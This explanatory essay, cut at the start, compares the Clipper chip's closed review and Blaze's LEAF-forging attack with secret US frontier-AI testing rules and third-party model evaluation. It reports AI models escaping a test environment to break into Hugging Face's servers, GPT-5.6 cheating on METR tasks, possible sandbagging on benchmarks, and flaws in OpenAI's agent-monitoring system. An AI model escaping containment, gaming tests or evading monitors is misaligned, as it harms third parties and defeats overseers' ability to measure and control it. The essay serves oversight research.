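- the chip's serial number, 32 bits long
- the session key, 80 bits long and encrypted with the unit key
- a checksum of 16 bits, a short number calculated from the other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false LEAF

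The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. Investigators who intercepted a call would use the family key to open the LEAF and read the serial number. They would then get the two halves of the unit key from the agencies, combine them and unlock the session key. This worked only if callers sent a genuine LEAF, so a chip would not decrypt anything until it received a LEAF with a correct checksum.

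### Five cryptographers and five weeks

The White House had promised to show the cipher to "respected experts from outside the government" who would publish their findings. Officials invited 11 people, who had to obtain security clearances and keep the details secret. Six declined. The five who accepted were Ernest Brickell of the Sandia weapons laboratory, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Maher was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the same time, so he had a stake in the outcome.

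The reviewers had generous access to Skipjack. Its designer explained the entire cipher and the reason for each feature at a three-day meeting in June (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, *SKIPJACK Review*, 1993). The head of the NSA's evaluation team described how its specialists had tried to break it. Over the next month the reviewers ran tests on an NSA supercomputer, looked for known types of weakness and compared Skipjack with ciphers that protected classified information. They met for another three days in July and published their report on 28 July, just over five weeks after they had started.

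The outside reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they concentrated on checking how the NSA had designed and tested the Skipjack cipher. They also ran some tests of their own, which NSA staff helped to program. Their confidence depended partly on the NSA's account that dozens of people had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year.

The reviewers first considered an attacker who tried every key. Skipjack keys had 80 bits and DES keys had 56, so searching for a Skipjack key would take 2^24, or about 17 million, times as much work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for breaking Skipjack to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. The reviewers also found no significant risk of a faster method, and Denning later told Congress that the cipher contained no hidden trapdoor.

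The conclusions in the July report covered only Skipjack. The NSA had briefed the reviewers on the LEAF, but parts of the escrow system were unfinished, so they left the whole system for a later report. They warned that the security of encrypted communications depended on every part of the system. The July report gave good reason to trust the cipher but no assurance that the access mechanism would work.

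### How Blaze forged a LEAF

Blaze was starting his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when NSA staff came to explain Clipper. With the agency's permission, he and a colleague posted a factual summary of the briefing online. The NSA then invited him to its headquarters and gave him prototype encryption cards, code-named Tessera, for protecting email and files. The cards used a newer chip with the same type of LEAF. He asked to publish his results, and the NSA agreed.

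Matt Blaze did not have the family key or the design of Skipjack. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) describes how he instead gave the card altered LEAFs through its normal interface and observed which ones it accepted. The card rejected any LEAF that had even one bit changed or came from an earlier session. But a receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could only test the checksum and could not tell whether the LEAF contained the real session key.

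A 16-bit checksum has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so a random string of 128 bits had a one in 65,536 chance of passing. Someone who wanted to avoid a wiretap could try random strings on their own card until it accepted one, then send that string as the LEAF. Each try took about 38 milliseconds:

65,536 × 0.038 seconds = 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

This is an average, and about 37 per cent of searches would take longer. The recipient's unmodified device would accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message normally. Investigators who opened the false LEAF would find random numbers in place of the serial number and session key.

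Blaze thought a longer checksum would be a more robust defence than slowing down the card. The table shows the average search time for three checksum lengths at the speed he measured.

| Checksum | Possible values | One card | 60 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5 years | 1 month |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

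The LEAF had no unused space, but Blaze suggested making room for a 32-bit checksum by leaving out 16 bits of the encrypted session key. Investigators could find the missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities, which he estimated would take a few seconds at most with suitable hardware.

His attack did not help anyone read another person's messages. A 42-minute delay made it impractical for telephone calls but not for email or stored files, and he built a working file-encryption program that used it. Two people who both wanted to avoid wiretaps could more easily have the recipient's card generate a LEAF and load it back into itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

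### Whether the designers already knew

The New York Times ran the story at the top of its front page under the headline "Flaw Found in Federal Plan for Wiretapping". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the Clipper standard, replied in June 1994 that the designers had fully understood such attacks from the beginning. Its statement, which Ferguson reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), described the short checksum as a compromise. It said the designers had lengthened the serial number from 25 to 32 bits so that several manufacturers could make chips. Companies had opposed any checksum because transmission errors could then make the devices difficult to use, and they accepted one only if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. That left 16 bits for the checksum after the serial number and session key.

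NIST's explanation is plausible, although it had an obvious reason to deny that the government had made a mistake. The NSA's cryptographers could easily have done the arithmetic, and the government had disclosed the length of the checksum. In January 1994, before Blaze wrote his paper, Ken Shirriff pointed out in an online discussion group that the checksum might be vulnerable to this kind of search.

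NIST's defence is more convincing for telephones than for the Tessera card, whose users could often wait 42 minutes. NIST said the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version. If the designers already knew about the weakness, Blaze's work mainly informed everyone else, including the investigators who would have relied on the LEAF. The RBMK's designers had also known about a defect that the operators didn't know about, though the consequences were far worse.

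Blaze thought that Clipper would have failed even with a stronger checksum. The database of unit keys would have been an attractive target for thieves, and customers had little reason to buy special hardware when software could encrypt their messages almost for free.

### Skipjack after declassification

The government published Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The cipher scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and cryptographers tested its strength by attacking versions with fewer rounds. A team led by Eli Biham of the Technion in Israel released its first observations on 25 June, after several hours of work, according to *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998).

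A week later the team had broken a slightly altered version of Skipjack. The original uses 320 XOR operations, which combine two strings of bits. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998), by Biham and colleagues, showed that with three of these operations removed, an attacker could find the key in seconds on a personal computer, using about 500 messages of the attacker's choice. The team concluded that Skipjack did not have a large margin of safety. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in his newsletter Crypto-Gram, called the design sound but "very fragile".

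Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, attacked 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, the closest any attack came to the full cipher. Skipjack divides each 64-bit block into four words. The attack relies on the fact that if two blocks differ only in the second word when they enter a certain series of 24 rounds, they cannot differ only in the first word when they leave it. An attacker can therefore eliminate every key that would imply such a result.

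With 31 rounds, each suitable pair of messages eliminated about 2^32 keys in about as many steps. The complete attack took about 2^78 encryptions, a quarter of the number needed to try all 2^80 keys but still far too many to be practical. With all 32 rounds, each pair would eliminate only about 2^16 keys, while the analysis would still take at least 2^32 steps, so trying every key would be faster.

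Public researchers made mistakes too. Granboulan (2002), in *Flaws in Differential Cryptanalysis of Skipjack*, showed that several published attacks on shortened versions of the cipher did not work. Phan (2002) announced an attack on all 32 rounds, but Kim and Phan (2009), in *Advanced differential-style cryptanalysis of the NSA's skipjack block cipher*, acknowledged that no attack on the full cipher had yet succeeded.

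The five reviewers had therefore been largely right about Skipjack, although they did not mention in their report how small its security margin was. They could hardly have anticipated the 31-round attack, because cryptographers had no general method for building such an attack in 1993. NIST's draft guidance dropped the cipher 23 years later, in 2016, although the reviewers had expected it to be safe from a search of every key for 30 to 40 years. However, agencies usually retire ciphers before anyone can break them, and Schneier (2016), in *New NIST Encryption Guidelines*, saw nothing sinister in the decision, because an 80-bit key was too short to be secure against modern computers.

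### What the case says about closed reviews

A closed review can be right about the part it examines and still miss a serious weakness elsewhere. The government had asked the five cryptographers mainly about the strength of Skipjack, but Blaze could avoid a wiretap without breaking it. The reviewers reasonably postponed their judgement on the LEAF because the escrow system was unfinished, but anyone who took their report as approval of the whole chip would have been misled.

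The case is weaker evidence that the group was too small, because nobody has shown that the five reviewers overlooked the short checksum. Two of them, Kent and Maher, later commented on Blaze's paper, and either might have raised the problem in 1993 if the group had issued a verdict on the LEAF. Still, a larger group will usually try more approaches, and at least two outsiders noticed the short checksum independently.

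Blaze also needed other people to let him publish. The NSA supplied the cards and did not object to his paper. Managers at Bell Laboratories defended him when executives elsewhere in AT&T could not understand why he would criticize technology the company was selling. A less tolerant employer could have used trade secrecy to stop him.

One case cannot show how often closed reviews miss flaws. Researchers would need to know how many such reviews have taken place and how many flaws they missed, including those still secret. Clipper is also unusual because the government wanted to sell it to the public and later declassified its cipher. Closed reviews at the nuclear weapons laboratories, where specialists spend whole careers on similar designs, may have a different record.

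### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Cryptographers generally believe that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing every cipher machine is slow and expensive. Publishing the design also lets independent experts look for mistakes before anyone relies on it.

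Skipjack met this standard, because Brickell and colleagues assumed in their analysis that an attacker knew the cipher. They still thought the government had to keep it secret. Publication could have revealed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information. It would also have let manufacturers build devices that worked with Clipper telephones but sent no valid LEAF, which the government needed to access calls.

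Kerckhoffs's principle works for ciphers because only a small, replaceable key has to stay secret. Nuclear weapon designs and frontier AI model weights have no such key. Anyone who obtains them has the dangerous information itself, and the owner cannot make a stolen copy useless by changing a key. Publishing them could cause harm even if outside experts found no mistakes in them.

A government can disclose only part of a system. American officials kept Skipjack secret but revealed that the LEAF had a 16-bit checksum, which was enough for outsiders to suspect they could forge a LEAF.

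## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier AI

In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. He gave the NSA, which had designed Clipper's cipher, the final say on which models are capable enough to need special handling. Developers can volunteer those models for government examination before release. Officials finished the rules for these examinations by August and showed them to selected companies, but have refused to publish them.

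### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it in full as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

The first was to develop a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to score a model, and these tasks measure "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies. The order contains no other definition, so developers cannot tell from the public text whether their model is covered.

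The only danger Section 3 requires the agencies to measure is cyber capability. The section does not mention biological weapons or models that act against their developers' wishes, though the agencies may test for other hazards. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security instead of broader AI safety.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organizations, which receive the model early partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

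Nothing in Section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models, according to the section's final paragraph. This disclaimer applies only to Section 3 and does not prevent an agency from restricting a model under another law. The Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic said it received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive*). The directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a nonprofit's lawsuit over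 the secret rules, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

The directive gave no specific details of the national security concern, so Anthropic had to rely on its own understanding of what officials thought they had found. The government believed it knew of a danger but at first did not properly explain it to the developer, who was best placed to fix it.

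The two sides then negotiated for several weeks. Anthropic added safeguards against using the models for cyberattacks, and the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on 30 June, as MeriTalk reported. Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had already returned for a small group of trusted partners, whose names the government has not published. According to Baran (2026), the department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or if circumstances changed.

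The legal basis for the directive is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether existing export rules could cover access to these models. A Biden administration rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

On 25 June, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day and more widely on 9 July.

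OpenAI's public and internal descriptions of the arrangement differed. In its launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had started with a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". As Altman described it, officials could veto individual customers, but the announcement could mean only that OpenAI kept them informed.

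Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI did receive a request, whereas Anthropic received an order. But the request came while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could hurt its business. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's review is voluntary "in name only". The administration has used its power only briefly so far. Anthropic's public model was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for about two weeks.

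### What the framework reportedly contains

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time. It would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. A White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

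Officials went through the framework with industry representatives the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. People briefed on the meetings described the main provisions to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define either condition.
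- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

The limit on employees' access makes theft harder, but if it applies to the developer's safety staff, it could also leave fewer people looking for defects in the last weeks before release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. Testers would then examine something close to the final product, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems they found.

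The rules may already have changed. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Some in the industry complained that officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work, and others replied that it was meant to change as the technology developed.

### The lawsuit over the secret rules

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the government was using. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up under another part of Trump's order. The agencies did not produce the records, and the group sued on 1 September.

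Protect Democracy said it was not asking for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. Its lawyers pointed out in their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that Trump's order classifies only the benchmarking and does not describe the framework as classified. They also argued that delay would make the records useless, because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months and each review would be over before anyone could examine its rules.

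The government responded with 132 pages of records in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them from Protect Democracy and stressed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) how little of the framework they revealed. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. The government did supply an index of what it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarized. It lists 60 pages in all:

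- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners that could have a model before its release

The earliest message in the index dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The latest dates from 17 September, so they were still approving them under the new rules. At seven pages, the framework could hardly contain a detailed set of technical tests, so an attacker would probably learn little about how the NSA measures a model's skills if the framework were published.

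By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

### What is classified and what is only withheld

The government gave a different reason for withholding each kind of record. It withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Exemption 1 covers only information that officials have properly classified under an executive order, so the October letter implies that at least part of the framework is classified. In August, however, a White House official had treated it as unclassified.

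Officials may have classified the framework after August, or part of it may have been classified from the start. Obama's order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who read it at the White House meeting needed a clearance.

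The table separates the different secrets involved.

| Information | Legal position | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks and the threshold | Trump's order makes the benchmarking classified. | The NSA and other agencies |
| A model's test results | The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It does not require publication. | The agencies, and anyone they choose to tell |
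| The framework | An official called it unclassified in August. The government claimed the national security exemption in October. | The agencies and the companies they briefed |
| The names of trusted partners | The government claims exemptions for national security, cybersecurity information and commercial secrets. | The agencies and the developers concerned |
| The legal reasoning | The government claims that it is privileged. It does not claim that it is classified. | Government officials and lawyers |
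| The models | Developers protect the weights of closed models through trade secrecy. | The developers, with government access during a review |

If the test methods are secret, outside experts cannot check whether the tests measure the right hazards, and customers and rival developers may not learn that a model failed if the results are secret. Both problems are less serious when the model is public, because outsiders can run their own tests, as Blaze did with his Clipper card. They cannot do this before release, or with a model that the developer never releases.

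### The case against secret rules

The NSA sets the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch its mistakes. A benchmark can easily produce a wrong result. For instance, testers might give a model poor tools or too little time and conclude that it cannot carry out an attack, when a determined criminal could get it to do so.

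The framework could also measure the wrong thing. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argued that independent evaluators investigating the incident could not know whether the government's review tests for such behaviour. The public wording of Trump's order gives reason for concern, because a test of cyber capability measures whether a model can break into a computer but may not reveal whether it would do so without instructions.

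The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside assessors check the standard while it stays classified. They would come from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which already have secure facilities and technical staff. This would resemble the Clipper review, but with permanent institutions instead of a temporary panel. The centres would be independent of AI developers because they do not rely on their money, but less independent of the government because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

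Secret rules may also help the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues mainly that the big companies have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Three of the leading laboratories could also influence the draft. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that officials had not briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the review.

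The disadvantage to companies that only build models is limited, because the framework reportedly excludes open models and many companies with less advanced systems also appear likely to fall outside it. The disadvantage may be greater for companies that use the models. A trusted partner can use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in its own software before its competitors have access. Those competitors do not know how officials chose the partners, so they cannot tell whether they were left out because they were unsuitable or because they were out of favour.

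Other governments have a similar problem. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026), nobody outside could establish whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, those governments might have to wait until a model is released to test it themselves.

Not all critics of the secrecy want stricter regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a licensing system "behind closed doors" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought it was wrong to govern such an important technology through rules that were secret and voluntary. If officials show companies a secret rule, the companies can comply with it, but the public cannot tell whether they have.

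### The case for keeping the tests secret

Supporters of the secrecy have cited national security and noted that the framework is still evolving, according to The Daily Signal. The security argument is strong for the test tasks. A realistic test of cyber capability might contain working attack methods or details of unpatched software flaws. Publishing such a test could help attackers.

Developers could also use published tasks to manipulate the result. Unlike most benchmarks, this one gives companies a reason to want a low score, because a high score brings a government review and a possible delay. A developer who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them while leaving its other abilities intact, and one who knew the threshold could aim just below it. Even if nobody intends to cheat, published questions often end up in the text that developers use to train new models, and then a high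 score may only show that the model has seen the answers.

The tests are also new and may be poor, so officials might reasonably want to revise them several times before companies or foreign governments treat them as a settled standard. But new methods are more likely to contain mistakes, which makes outside review more important. Assessors with security clearances could examine the tests without making them public.

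These arguments give much less support to keeping the framework itself secret. A developer cannot train a model to cheat on a 30-day access period, a confidentiality clause or a rule about who may use the model. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) draws a contrast with the European Union, which publishes the criteria it uses to classify AI systems by risk. American officials could put the sensitive details in a classified annex, as the Drell panel did with nuclear weapons. But the government said in its October letter that it could not reasonably separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

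It is harder to argue for publishing the trusted partners' names. The government says it drew them from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Attackers would also learn from a published list which organizations had a powerful new model to steal. The Federation of American Scientists therefore asks only for the criteria, which officials could publish without naming anyone.

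### Frontier models on classified networks

Government employees already use some frontier models on networks that outsiders cannot reach. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the laboratory. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it on a classified network for work that would include nuclear security. OpenAI said that it would review the proposed uses carefully and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. The announcement did not describe any tests of the model in its new setting.

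In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work. It said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and were less likely to refuse when given classified material. That change makes them more useful to intelligence analysts, but it also means that outside tests of the public Claude models do not fully show how the government versions behave.

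A model might make a mistake at a weapons laboratory that it would never make elsewhere, because the public versions do not work with the same data. The scientist who noticed the mistake could not show the details to most of the developer's engineers. A cleared researcher from the company could examine the problem, but would then have to tell uncleared colleagues what to fix without revealing the secret calculation that exposed the mistake.

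## Outside testing and peer review of AI models, and what classification would remove

The leading AI companies let outside specialists test many of their models before release. These third-party evaluators usually depend on the goodwill of the developer, which decides how much they can see, how long they have and, in part, what they can publish. Companies reveal little about how they build their models, so this testing is the closest thing to peer review that most models get.

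### Who tests, and what they can see

METR, an American nonprofit, measures the length of tasks that models can complete without help. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Governments test models too. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers.

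The European Union's code of practice calls for AI developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | What testers get | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | They send the model prompts and read its answers. The developer tells them little else. | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
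| AL2, grey box | They also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it. | A large improvement in ability |
| AL3, white box | They can examine and retrain the whole model, and get comprehensive information about it. | A leap in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Even at the lowest level, a developer can give testers a version of the model without safeguards. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

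Grey-box access makes some measurements much more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 30 per cent of the time. A black-box tester who asks it 100 times will have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A grey-box tester can read the probability of each answer from a single run.

Documents and training data help testers interpret a model's behavior. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) could draw a unicorn in a specialized drawing language. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that this looks impressive only to someone unaware that the training data may have contained many similar drawings. They also warn that a developer could give testers one version of a model and sell another. Testers therefore need a reliable way to identify the version, which could be as simple as an arbitrary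 number that reveals nothing about the design.

### Days instead of weeks

Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Some testers said in July 2026 that their time was shrinking from weeks to days, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testers often had to share a single connection to the model, which limited how many requests they could send. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, blamed these problems on the voluntary system. He said evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies can refuse them access.

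METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to get a clear result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

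- If METR counted cheating as failure, the time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If it discarded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400.
- If it counted cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations let testers repair and rerun tests like these. However, more time would not settle what counts as cheating.

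### Who may publish the results

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators need the company's written approval before publishing their work. Anything a model produces before its public release is confidential. The company says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and never makes payment depend on the result.

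METR tested GPT-5.6 under a confidentiality agreement of this kind. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

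*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Computer security researchers commonly accept such a delay because it lets a company repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. The delay becomes a problem if the company can extend it indefinitely.

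### What outsiders have found

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. The testers needed expertise in both conventional hacking and AI for their attack, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to accounts that both organizations published that September.

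Outsiders can also find mistakes in a developer's methods without testing the model themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download, OpenAI tried in 2025 to retrain them to be dangerous in biology or cyberattacks, to see whether a criminal could do the same. Few outsiders had the computing power to repeat this work, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers, who found gaps relevant to the release decision. The company changed its retraining process in response and explained why it rejected some of their other recommendations. This was much closer to scientific peer review than a test of the finished model would have been.

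Outsiders with deeper access can test a company's precautions as well as its models. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to METR's report of October 2026. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. Customers could not have found these flaws, because OpenAI uses the system only internally.

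These cases show that outsiders can find problems that capable developers missed, but not how often this happens. Companies choose many of the tests and approve many of the reports, so the published cases may not be typical.

### Models that stay inside the company

Trade secrecy is most restrictive when a company uses a model only internally. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad months before the public could use anything similar. The article argues that companies have a growing incentive to keep such models to themselves, because releasing a model that speeds up research would also help their rivals.

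METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that testing an AI model just before release is not enough. That timing makes sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger their customers, but thieves could steal an unreleased AI model, employees could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes. OpenAI's models acted against the company's wishes when they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

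Outsiders cannot buy a company's internal model and reverse engineer it. OpenAI's contract terms also treat a model's outputs as confidential until its release, so evaluators may never be able to publish findings about a model that stays internal. Classification would therefore remove less outside scrutiny from internal models than from public ones.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

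OpenAI said an investigation found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the information was, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the break-in. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no further details. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details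 before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy OpenAI says they violated. Even if the company was justified, other employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. Employees of a classified project would also have to worry about prosecution.

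### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In November OpenAI announced that four organizations would place staff inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The arrangements give outsiders more access than usual, but OpenAI still controls much of it.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. They will look at training and internal use as well as evaluations. Transluce will have six weeks to review how OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the main conditions:

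- OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on any request for more access.
- It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report.
- Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Several safety researchers made the same criticism of the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees often tell evaluators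 what the evaluators are missing. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without the company's approval.

OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its restrictions protect real secrets but, like need-to-know rules, they rely on someone knowing in advance who has something useful to say.

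### What classification would change

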